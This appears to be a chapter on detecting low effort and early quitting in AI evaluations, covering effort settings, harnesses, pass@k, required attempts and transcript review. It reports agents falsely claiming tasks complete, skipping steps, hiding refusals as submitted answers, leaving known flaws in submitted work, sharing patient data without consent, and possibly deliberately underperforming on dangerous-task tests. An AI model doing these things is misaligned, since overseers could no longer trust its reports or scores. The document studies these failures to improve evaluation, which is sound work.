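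GPT-5.2, however, improved much more than the overall result suggests. Its median error fell from 70.6% at low effort to 39.0% at medium and 37.3% at high. The older GPT-4.1, which doesn't write thinking tokens, had a median error of 38.7%, so the extra effort may only have fixed a problem that GPT-5.2 had at its low setting. A tester who looked only at the average for all the models would have missed that low effort badly understated what GPT-5.2 could do.

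The highest effort setting isn't always the best. In June 2026, Anthropic corrected the system card for Claude Fable 5, which had named maximum effort as the model's best setting on Vending-Bench, a simulation of running a vending-machine business. The model had done best at high effort. A single best result could be luck, but it is another reason to test the top setting against lower ones.

A plateau therefore shows only that raising one effort setting, with particular prompts, tools and limits, didn't improve results. The model may have reached the limit of its capability, but it's also possible that the setting didn't change how much work the model did, or that the model repeated a failing method, hit a cap on length or cost, or faced tasks that nobody could solve.

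### The software around the model

An agent runs in a program called a harness, which gives the model its instructions, carries out its tool calls and controls which earlier text stays in its context. The same model can score very differently in two harnesses.

Suppose a model solves 60% of a set of long tasks with a basic harness and 95% with one that saves notes on the model's progress and feeds them back to it. A tester who used only the basic harness might conclude that the model couldn't do 40% of the tasks.

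The two scores measure different things, so the higher one doesn't make the lower one wrong. If users will have the saved notes, the notes are part of the system, and 95% is the better estimate of what it can do. The 60% score is the relevant one for how well the model keeps track of its own work without that help.

A harness can also make a capable model fail. Caciolai and colleagues found that Kimi K2.6 scored close to zero in the harness they used for the other agents, because that harness dropped the model's reasoning and tool calls. With another harness, it solved 66.5% of the English tasks within three runs. No effort setting would have revealed this ability in the first harness, and a tester who saw only the scores could have concluded that the model was completely incapable or was refusing to try at all.

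### Equal budgets

A higher effort setting usually costs more, so to compare longer thinking with other uses of the same computing, a tester gives each method an equal total budget of tokens or money. Suppose one attempt of 30,000 tokens succeeds 60% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens succeeds 25% of the time. Three short attempts also use 30,000 tokens, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.75³, or 58%. The long attempt's advantage over a single short one would then come almost entirely from using more tokens. But the three short attempts are as useful as the long one only if somebody can recognise the right answer.

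Sun and colleagues ran a related comparison that fixed the number of attempts instead of the cost. Using existing runs of the 113 software tasks, they calculated how each model would do if it had one attempt and a second only if the first failed. In the table, "top" means xhigh for the GPT models and maximum for GLM-5.2. For GLM-5.2, "low" means the setting called high. Average cost per task is in brackets.

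| Model | Low, then low | Low, then top | Top, then top |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 2.8% ($0.03) | 57.1% ($0.31) | 70.6% ($0.43) |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.6% ($1.69) | 76.8% ($3.80) | 79.9% ($6.04) |
| GLM-5.2 | 52.7% ($4.78) | 57.5% ($5.50) | 61.5% ($6.14) |

The GPT-5.6-luna row is strong evidence that effort affects the outcome. A second low-effort attempt could not replace a high-effort one, and an evaluator who tested the model only at low effort would have concluded that it could do almost none of these tasks. Two top-effort attempts cost about 15 times as much as two low-effort ones. But the model solved only five of the 113 tasks in four low-effort attempts per task, so spending the same money on more low-effort attempts would probably not have closed the gap. For GLM-5.2, the costs are closer, and making the second attempt at the top setting added 4.8 points and cost 15% more.

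Equal budgets don't guarantee equal work, because a budget is only an upper limit and a model that quits early leaves most of it unused. A budget can also be too small to test anything. Hobor and colleagues defined low effort for DeepSeek's reasoning model as a limit of 2,000 thinking tokens. Under that limit, the model gave no valid answer to 88.8% of the questions, mostly because it ran out of tokens while still thinking, not because it chose to stop. With 16,000 tokens, it answered every question.

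Qwen3.5-27B shows how much such a limit can lower a score. Jiang and Zhai limited it to 24,000 tokens on the puzzles about people in a line. Every answer it finished in the original wording was right, but it got only 87% of all the puzzles right because it didn't finish the rest. However, leaving out unfinished runs can overstate a model's ability if those runs are also the hardest.

The same token limit can also restrict some tasks more than others. Caciolai and colleagues first set a limit of about 131,000 tokens for the open models. This mainly cut short runs in Chinese, Japanese and Hindi, including up to 44% of the Hindi runs, and they had to repeat the runs that failed for this reason with a higher limit.

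### Repeated attempts and pass@k

Another way to look for hidden ability is to run a model many times on the same task without changing anything. Researchers write pass@k for the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a tester has already run n attempts and c of them succeeded, the usual estimate is

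pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 2 successes in 10 attempts, for example, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%.

Repeated attempts can reveal an ability that a model usually doesn't use. Suppose a model quits a task 90% of the time but solves it in 90% of the attempts it finishes. Its success rate is 9%, but its pass@10 is 61% and its pass@50 is 99%. A model that works hard every time and succeeds by luck in 9% of attempts has the same pass@k. To tell the two apart, the tester has to look at how the failed attempts ended. If a model always quits, pass@k stays at zero no matter how able the model is.

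On a single run, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 14.0 points lower in other languages than in English. The gap narrowed to 9.1 points when one success in three runs was enough and widened to 17.5 points when all three had to succeed. Claude could therefore often solve the translated tasks but did so less reliably, and inconsistent effort is one possible reason. Extra attempts did not recover the loss for most of the other agents.

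Pass@k also gives credit for guessing. Sun and colleagues counted a multiple-choice science question as solved if any of four attempts was right. Each question has four options, so a model that guessed at random would get credit for 68% of them. On their competition mathematics problems, where the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, ten random guesses would succeed only about 1% of the time.

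Someone also has to pick out the successful attempt, which gives the model extra help. Sun and colleagues recommend starting at the lowest setting and retrying at the highest only after an outside check finds a failure. On a set of command-line tasks, this raised GPT-5.6-sol's success rate from 83.0% at its top setting to 88.6% and cut the cost by 17.4%. The method could not score below the top setting for any model, because the researchers calculated its score from existing runs and counted every task solved at either setting. An evaluator can use the method to find recoverable failures cheaply, but the score reflects both the model and the checker, since telling a model that its answer to a yes-or-no question is wrong also tells it the right answer.

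### Required attempts and smaller steps

In a required attempt, the tester keeps the task and tools the same but doesn't accept a refusal or an unfinished answer. If the model then succeeds, it was able to do the task under those conditions. This is the most direct way to test a model on tasks it has abandoned, including any that Claude gave up on early in other languages.

A failed required attempt is harder to interpret, because the model can comply without trying. It might write a plausible number after a few lines of working, or run a check without reading the result. The tester should therefore require complete working and confirm that the model did more work than in its free attempt. On a multiplication problem, the tester could check that the model wrote out every partial product and added them up.

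Instructions to keep going can also include help with the task. "Multiply by each digit in turn, then add the results" gives the model a method, while "give a complete answer to every problem" mostly just requires it to answer. If a program sends "keep working" only after wrong answers, the model can also infer from the message that its answer is wrong, so the program should send it at the same points whether the answer is right or not. Even a plain requirement may suggest that the task has a solution, so some of the tasks should be impossible. A model that has understood such a task would report that it is impossible, while one that is merely complying will produce an answer anyway.

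Splitting a task into steps keeps the goal the same but changes how much the model has to do at once. It can show that the model can do each part and fails only when it has to organise, remember or finish the whole. But whoever chooses the steps may also be solving the hardest part. In the million-move Tower of Hanoi, for example, a program supplied the strategy and tracked the position.

The tester can measure this help by comparing three conditions. Suppose a model solves 20% of tasks when it does each in one go, 45% when it writes its own plan and then receives one step at a time, and 80% when the tester writes the plan. The first 25-point gain comes from working through a plan the model could make itself, and the other 35 points depend on the tester's plan. The 25 points may not all come from extra effort, because if each step starts in a new chat, the model no longer sees its earlier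 mistakes.

### Crossing encouragement with required effort

None of the designs so far changes the model's confidence. A tester can study confidence and effort together by using four conditions, in which the model is either encouraged or not, and either required to make an effort or left to decide how much to make. The model gets the same 200 tasks in every condition, in new chats. The encouraging message says that the model is likely to succeed, but doesn't give it a method or ask it to work harder. The two conditions without encouragement include a neutral message of the same length, because unrelated text alone can shorten a model's thinking.

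The invented results below show what each of the three views predicts. Each cell gives the share of tasks the model answered correctly, then the share it answered incorrectly. The model abandoned the rest.

| View | Free effort, neutral | Free effort, encouraged | Required effort, neutral | Required effort, encouraged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence hides ability | 33% / 2% | 50% / 3% | 95% / 5% | 95% / 5% |
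| Overconfidence is the larger problem | 33% / 40% | 35% / 55% | 60% / 40% | 60% / 40% |
| Falling effort marks a real limit | 33% / 5% | 33% / 12% | 33% / 67% | 33% / 67% |

In the top row, encouragement adds 17 points when the model is free to stop and nothing when it has to finish. This means that confidence affects the score through effort. The tester can check this against the logs. If the model solves 95% of the tasks it works through, its scores of 33% and 50% mean that it worked through about 35% of the tasks without encouragement and 53% with it. If the logs show no such increase, encouragement must have worked in some other way.

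The tester also has to confirm that the message changed the model's confidence, by asking the model to estimate its chance of success before it starts. Otherwise the encouragement may have acted as an instruction to work harder. The multiplication prompts have this problem because they combined reassurance with demands for effort and checking.

Scores of 95% leave little room for improvement, so this test could miss a second effect of encouragement. Harder tasks, on which the model scores around 70% when effort is required, would be more informative. If adding encouragement raised that score to 80%, it would be doing more than getting the model to finish, perhaps by making it check its work more carefully.

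In the overconfidence row, encouragement mostly turns abandoned tasks into wrong answers. Required effort helps only because it includes checking, which catches some mistakes before the model submits them. A tester who recorded only right answers would see a rise from 33% to 60% and could mistake it for evidence of low confidence. The wrong answers, and the confidence the model stated just before submitting them, would point to overconfidence instead.

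In the bottom row, the model gets 33% right in all four conditions, and requiring effort only replaces abandoned tasks with wrong answers. This suggests a limit under that setup, provided the model did more work when the tester required it. If it didn't use more tokens, tool calls or checks, the requirement failed and the result is not evidence of a limit. Even if it did more work, it might still succeed with another harness, a better method or smaller steps.

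The number of tasks also matters. With 200 tasks per condition, a difference between 33% and 50% is about 3.5 times its standard error, so chance is a poor explanation. With 30 tasks, it is only about 1.4 times, and the same difference could easily arise by chance. A real model may also fit different rows on different kinds of task, so the tester should check each kind separately before averaging the results.

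The same experiment can also test whether learning the results changes the model's later confidence. After the required attempts, the tester tells the model how it did in half of the chats and sends a neutral message in the other half. In every chat, the model then gets new tasks of the same kind and chooses how much effort to spend on them. If low confidence had been sustaining itself, a model that learns it succeeded should state higher confidence, work through more of the new tasks, and solve more of them.

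## Finding low effort in test results and reporting it

Few published evaluations vary encouragement and required effort. Most report one score per model, so anyone who suspects low effort has to look for it in the transcripts, which record each run's messages, tool calls and results. A transcript can show that a model stopped before finishing, but it seldom shows whether more work would have succeeded, and even less often whether the model stopped because of low confidence.

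### How a run ended

*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) gave agents 47 simulated cases in which a patient needs help getting care, such as replacing a broken walker. An agent could take up to 150 actions, saw how many it had left, and closed the case by calling a tool named "finish". Fourteen models attempted each case three times, and 1,053 of the 1,974 runs missed at least one required outcome. In 744 of those, the agent called "finish" with required work still undone. Only 219 reached the action limit. The other 90 ended some other way, possibly at a separate cap of 300 model responses.

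Unused budget helps separate these cases. Gemini 3.7 Flash averaged about 46 steps per case, and all 87 of its incomplete runs ended before the limit, so a higher limit would probably not have helped. Inkling used all 150 actions in 54% of its runs, yet reached every required outcome in only 8%. A higher limit might help Inkling, but its results also show that a model can use its whole budget and still get little done.

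Agents that stopped early had usually started the work, with only 3% of early finishes coming before the agent had carried out a single operation, such as placing an order. Many agents seem to have thought they were done. Of 717 closing summaries that clearly claimed the case was complete, 233 came from runs that had missed a required outcome. Claude Opus 5's claims were right 88% of the time, compared with 30% for Claude Haiku 4.5. A false claim of completion suggests overconfidence more than an expectation of failure, although the researchers did not ask the agents how confident they were.

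The researchers' main explanation for the failures is that the models could carry out a plan but had trouble finding one, rather than that they lacked effort. When the researchers gave two of the models a working route through each case, the share of runs that reached every outcome without breaking a rule rose from 29.8% to 91.5% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and from 44.0% to 97.2% for Muse Spark 1.2. But the route also served as a checklist, so it may have prevented early finishes by showing the agent what was left to do. An agent could have trouble finding a plan, or stop early because it thinks it is done, without having low confidence. The experiment also can't show how often the agents would have found a route themselves if they had kept looking.

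The tool call that ends a run can be misleading too. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 audit of 6,390 transcripts by Wynne and Ududec of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. One model had refused about 30% of its tasks by submitting refusals through the tool meant for answers. In a log that recorded only "answer submitted", these refusals would have looked like attempts.

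### Skipped steps and claims of impossibility

Low effort can also occur in a run that passes. In one task that Mohl and colleagues examined, GPT-5.4 had to run three scripts from a published study and report the labels on the final plot. It considered doing only the minimum, never ran the scripts, and copied the labels from the plotting code. The answer was correct, but the run gives almost no evidence about whether the model could reproduce the study. An evaluator who reviews only failed runs would miss this kind of low effort.

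An agent may skip a step for reasons other than saving work. In the patient-advocacy cases, agents often shared information without the patient's consent. Yet among the runs that reached every required outcome, those that broke a rule averaged 80 steps, compared with 56 for the rest. When Vasudevan and colleagues compared pairs of runs by the same model on the same case, the run that broke a rule was shorter in only a third of the pairs.

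Evaluators should separately check an agent's claims that something can't be done, which is easiest when they know the task has a solution. For every patient-advocacy case, a program had found a permitted route to all the required outcomes and then followed it using only the agent's tools. An agent that declared any of these cases impossible would therefore be wrong, even in the two cases where none of the 42 runs reached every outcome.

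An agent can work hard and still falsely claim that something is impossible. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu et al., 2026) examined 800 runs by agents given 100 research tasks drawn from published science. In one run, GLM-5.2 spent about 100 tool calls on a problem with the strongest image-restoration models. It concluded that they did not work on its hardware and fell back on weaker ones. The real cause was leftover processes from programs that GLM-5.2 had stopped, which it had noted elsewhere in its log.

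An agent can also give up on part of a task while it keeps working on the rest. In another run, an agent had six sub-problems, and its score was the average of the six results. One result was −12.1, and the agent correctly identified it as the main problem. After one failed attempt, it wrote that the data limited how well it could do on that sub-problem, but nobody tested whether this was true. It then spent its remaining effort raising an already good result from 0.38 to 0.79, which improved the average by only 0.07. Raising the −12.1 halfway to zero would have improved the average by about 1.0. A reviewer can't detect this kind of quitting from total tokens or turns and has to look at how the agent divided its work.

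### A coded example of early termination

Reviewers sort failures into named types, or codes, to compare many runs. Fei and colleagues use 45 codes, including "premature termination", which they define as "giving up or raising exceptions at the first sign of execution friction". The table shows how they coded five runs that scored zero for delivering no usable result.

| Model | What happened | Code |
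|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-max | Wrote a hypothesis and stopped after four turns, about 65 seconds | Premature termination |
| Qwen3.7-max | Started a forecasting job, then asked the user what to focus on next | Environment interaction failure |
| Qwen3.7-max | Kept rebuilding a simulation until the system ended the run after about 27 minutes | Goal drift |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Kept loading a large document as images until the request failed | Failure to re-plan |
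| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Completed the study but left brackets out of the results file | Delivery failure |

The agents that scored zero did very different amounts of work. Only the first two stopped on their own, and they ended in almost the same way. The first said it was "ready for your next instruction", and the second asked the user a question, but no user was there to answer either of them. Yet the first ending is coded as shallow thinking and the second as an engineering fault. A count of premature terminations would include only one of them.

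The first run's code also fits poorly, because the run had met no difficulty when it stopped. The model may have treated the task as a conversation, as GPT-5 seems to have done when it paused for permission in *NL2Repo-Bench*. If so, a clearer instruction that nobody would reply might have fixed both runs, but encouragement would not have fixed either.

In 82.5% of these 800 runs, the agent identified a serious flaw in its own work and submitted the work unchanged. Stopping early was much less common. Together with fiddling with minor settings and sticking to a failed approach, it made up about 3% of all the failures the researchers recorded. One agent reported that its simple forecasting model had beaten a neural network by 22.4%, but wrote in its self-review that the network was almost certainly broken and the finding therefore "uninterpretable". It could have retrained the network or added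 a simpler comparison in a single line of code, but it did neither and left the 22.4% in the abstract. A reviewer can find this kind of low effort after a correct self-check by listing the problems an agent names and looking for what it did about each.

All the runs had fixed limits on time and tokens. Fei and colleagues did not compare failures with the budget remaining, so they can't rule out that a shortage of either contributed to early stopping.

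### How far reviewers agree

Two reviewers who seldom flag anything will agree on most runs by chance. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of runs on which the reviewers agree and p_e is the share expected by chance. Suppose each reviewer flags 10% of runs as low effort. They would agree on 82% of runs even if they flagged at random (0.9² + 0.1²). If they actually agree on 90%, κ is 0.44, less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

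Human reviewers can disagree even about fairly simple labels. Two reviewers sorted the patient-advocacy runs by whether the model claimed completion in its closing summary. Their agreement (κ) was 0.48, and other reviewers had to settle the disagreements. In the study of research agents, three experts reached 0.85 on a sample of 50 runs, but only after revising the codes over five rounds. Agreement on new runs could be lower. Fei and colleagues are less confident in the group of codes that includes premature termination, because those codes depend more on judgement and less on files that reviewers can compare.

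AI reviewers make it practical to read thousands of transcripts, but their agreement with experts depends on what they can access. An AI judge that could open each run's files and execute its code reached a κ of 0.75 against the experts on individual codes, while one given only the transcript in a single request reached 0.53. The researchers do not report agreement separately for each code, so the judge could be better or worse than this at recognising early termination.

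Mohl and colleagues built AI scanners for four flaws in tests, such as leaked answers and broken tools, and compared them with human labels. Agreement, measured by a form of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, ranged from 0.15 to 0.76, depending on the scanner model and the flaw. The scanners did worst on broken tools, partly because they lacked information about which obstacles the test designers had intended. This suggests that scanners could also struggle to detect low effort, since a reviewer has to know whether an agent quit at an obstacle it could have overcome. The human reviewers could see the scanners' output when they graded the final set, which may have raised agreement.

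Even a fairly good scanner will produce many false alarms when low effort is rare. GPT-5.4's scanner for broken tools caught 74% of the affected runs and correctly cleared 89% of the others. Suppose a scanner for early quitting were equally accurate, and 50 of 1,000 runs had quit early. It would catch 37 of them but also flag about 105 runs that had not quit early. About a quarter of its flags would be right, so a person would have to check them before anyone reported a rate.

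Finding no early quits in a small sample of transcripts is weak evidence that they are rare. If 5% of runs contain an early quit and reviewers catch 80% of them, the chance of finding none in 75 transcripts is (1 − 0.05 × 0.8)⁷⁵, or just under 5%. With a scanner that catches only half, it takes about 120 transcripts to make that chance as low. Mohl and colleagues recommend about these sample sizes for ruling out a rate of 5% or more.

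An AI judge can be consistent without being accurate, and running it again won't reveal a mistake it makes every time. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), a judge graded the same customer-service runs twice. Its two sets of grades matched 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark's own scoring only 56.2% of the time.

A reviewer might also notice that a run failed and still misidentify the cause. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes premature termination from two opposite errors: continuing after the task is complete and repeating earlier steps without reason. The best model tested without further tools, GPT-5.1, correctly attributed only 18.15% of failures. The paper's own system turns each run into a structured record of reasoning and actions, then checks for each type of failure separately. Its accuracy ranged from 28% to 54%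 on runs built for the purpose.

Bi and colleagues took runs in which the agent had succeeded, introduced a known fault such as an early stop, and recorded where they put it. An evaluator could also use this method to test whether a reviewer, human or AI, can detect low effort before trusting that reviewer with real transcripts. Because the original run succeeded, the evaluator would know that the agent could do the task.

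### Lessons from human testing

Psychologists and education researchers have faced this problem for decades, because people often take tests that have no consequences for them. In 2005, Steven Wise and Xiaojing Kong proposed measuring effort by response time. They set a minimum time for each question, below which a person could hardly have read and considered it. Response-time effort is then

questions answered at or above the minimum time ÷ all questions.

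Someone who answers 45 of 50 questions at a plausible speed scores 0.9 for effort. The measure doesn't require asking people whether they tried, but it can't detect someone who stares at a question for a minute and then guesses.

Clock time is a poor measure of an AI model's effort because it depends on the hardware and on how busy the service is. A minimum amount of work is a better standard. The route that the program found for the broken walker takes 27 operations, so an agent that stops after ten has probably left something out, although a shorter route may exist. The minimum should be based on the task rather than the typical length of other models' runs, since a strong model may need far less text than a weak one.

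Education researchers have also run experiments that change effort. In a study published in 2019, Uri Gneezy and colleagues gave some students in the United States and Shanghai an envelope of cash just before a mathematics test and took money back for each question they got wrong or left blank. The students had no time to learn more mathematics, so any gain had to come from effort. Scores rose in the United States but not in Shanghai. The test without the cash incentive had therefore exaggerated the difference in ability between the two groups.

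The same can happen when evaluators compare two AI models that differ in how readily they quit. Because of this difference, evaluators also can't estimate the effect of low effort in one model and use that estimate to correct another's results.

Researchers still disagree about how much motivation affects IQ scores. In 2011, Angela Duckworth and colleagues combined earlier experiments and found that material rewards raised scores by an average of 0.64 standard deviations, almost 10 IQ points, with larger gains among people who had scored below average. But in 2022, Timothy Bates and Gilles Gignac found that effort affected scores only slightly in several studies of healthy adult volunteers. Both results could be true of the people tested, because volunteers who already try hard can't try much harder.

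Correlations between effort and scores can't settle the dispute, because hard questions can lower both, in people and in AI models. But evaluators have an advantage over psychologists because they can rerun a model from the same starting point, and the model won't remember the first attempt.

### Estimating success on abandoned tasks

Once reviewers have identified the abandoned tasks, the evaluator has to decide how to count them. Suppose a model fully attempts 120 of 200 tasks, solves 84 of those, and quits the other 80. Its observed success rate is 42% (84/200), but its success rate among full attempts is 70% (84/120).

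The full-effort success rate could be anywhere from 42%, if the model could have solved none of the abandoned tasks, to 82%, if it could have solved them all. Analyzing the 120 completed attempts can't narrow this range without an assumption about the 80 abandoned tasks.

Reporting 70% assumes that the model would have done as well on the tasks it quit as on those it attempted. That would be reasonable if it quit at random, but models often quit when a task looks hard, so the tasks they fully attempt tend to be easier. If the evaluator then requires an attempt at all 80 abandoned tasks and the model solves 20, its success rate on them is 25%, and the estimate for the whole set is 104/200, or 52%.

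Adjusting for difficulty helps only partly. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard:

| Tasks | Fully attempted | Solved by choice | Abandoned | Solved when required | Total solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 easy | 90 | 75 (83%) | 10 | 5 (50%) | 80 |
| 100 hard | 30 | 9 (30%) | 70 | 15 (21%) | 24 |

If the evaluator gives both halves equal weight and uses only the full attempts, the estimate is the average of 83% and 30%, or about 57%. This is much better than 70% but still above 52%, because the model also quit the harder tasks within each half.

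A score based only on full attempts also rewards quitting. A second model that fully attempts all 200 tasks and solves the same 104 would get 52%, while the first model gets 70%, although both can do the same tasks. Removing people who guess too quickly from the results of a human test causes the same problem if their ability differs from that of the rest.

A random sample of the abandoned tasks may be enough. If the evaluator tests 40 of the 80 and the model solves 10, the estimate is again 52%, with a margin of about 4 points to account for the 40 untested tasks. The sample has to be random because choosing tasks that look promising would push the estimate up.

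The required attempts can also be used to check the model's confidence. When it had to finish the 80 tasks it had quit, it solved 25% of them. If its average estimate of success before quitting was 6%, it was underconfident by 19 percentage points. If the estimate was 25%, its confidence was about right on average, and it may have quit because a 25% chance of success was too low for it to continue.

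### How scoring rules change the headline figure

The patient-advocacy runs show how much a score depends on what the evaluator counts as success. These are three scores for the same runs:

| Model | Reached every outcome | Also broke no rule | Did both in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.6% | 52.5% | 27.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 61.7% | 36.9% | 19.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 53.9% | 46.1% | 36.2% |

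Claude Opus 5 leads GPT-5.6 Terra by 28 points on the first measure and trails it by 8 on the last. These figures are all correct, but they measure different things. The first is closest to measuring whether a model can get the patient what they need, the second adds whether it does so properly, and the third adds whether it can do so every time. With only 47 cases, some of the differences may be due to chance. Vasudevan and colleagues found no significant difference between the best model and the next five on the second measure.

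How an evaluation treats early finishes can change a score just as much. Across all 14 models, 46.7% of runs reached every required outcome. If the researchers had left out the 744 runs in which the agent ended the run with work unfinished, the figure would have been 74.9% (921 of 1,230). They counted those runs as failures, which is right for measuring what the agents delivered. They repeated runs in which their own software failed, since those failures had nothing to do with the agent. An evaluator should settle such rules before seeing the scores, because afterward it would be easy to reclassify a disappointing early stop as a technical fault.

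### What to report

A reader can judge whether low effort affected a result only if the evaluator reports how the model worked and how its runs ended. A useful report would state:

- The effort setting, along with the thinking tokens, tool calls and turns the model actually used.
- The limits on tokens, time, actions and cost, and how much of each budget remained when runs ended.
- How many runs ended with a finished answer, a refusal, a false claim of completion, a question to an absent user, a limit or a technical fault, and how reliably reviewers agreed on these labels.
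- The model's confidence before each attempt, with the exact question and whether the evaluator asked it in a separate chat.
- The success rate when the model could choose its own effort and the success rate when it had to attempt every task, with wrong answers and abandoned tasks counted separately.
- Any help that came with the required attempts, such as a method, a plan or a message that an answer was wrong.

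For the 200-task example, the main result would read: "At medium effort, the model solved 42% of tasks, answered 18% incorrectly and abandoned 40%. When required to attempt the abandoned tasks, it solved a quarter of them, which raises the total to 52%." If the evaluator hasn't required the model to attempt the abandoned tasks, the report should give the total as a range from 42% to 82%.

Someone deciding whether to deploy the model needs the first score, measured with the settings and instructions its users will have, because customers don't benefit from an ability the model doesn't use. A company could try to recover the missing 10 points by making the model attempt everything, but it would pay for 80 more attempts to gain 20 successes, and some of the 60 failures might reach customers as wrong answers.

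A risk assessment needs the second score, because a person who wants to misuse a model can tell it to continue, try again or supply a plan. Suppose a developer has promised stronger safeguards once a model can complete half of a set of dangerous tasks. The model would appear to be below that threshold with the first score, 42%, and above it with the second, 52%. Even 52% may be too low if the model met the requirement without working hard or deliberately performed below its ability. A risk assessment should therefore treat 52% as a lower bound on the model's ability to do those tasks.
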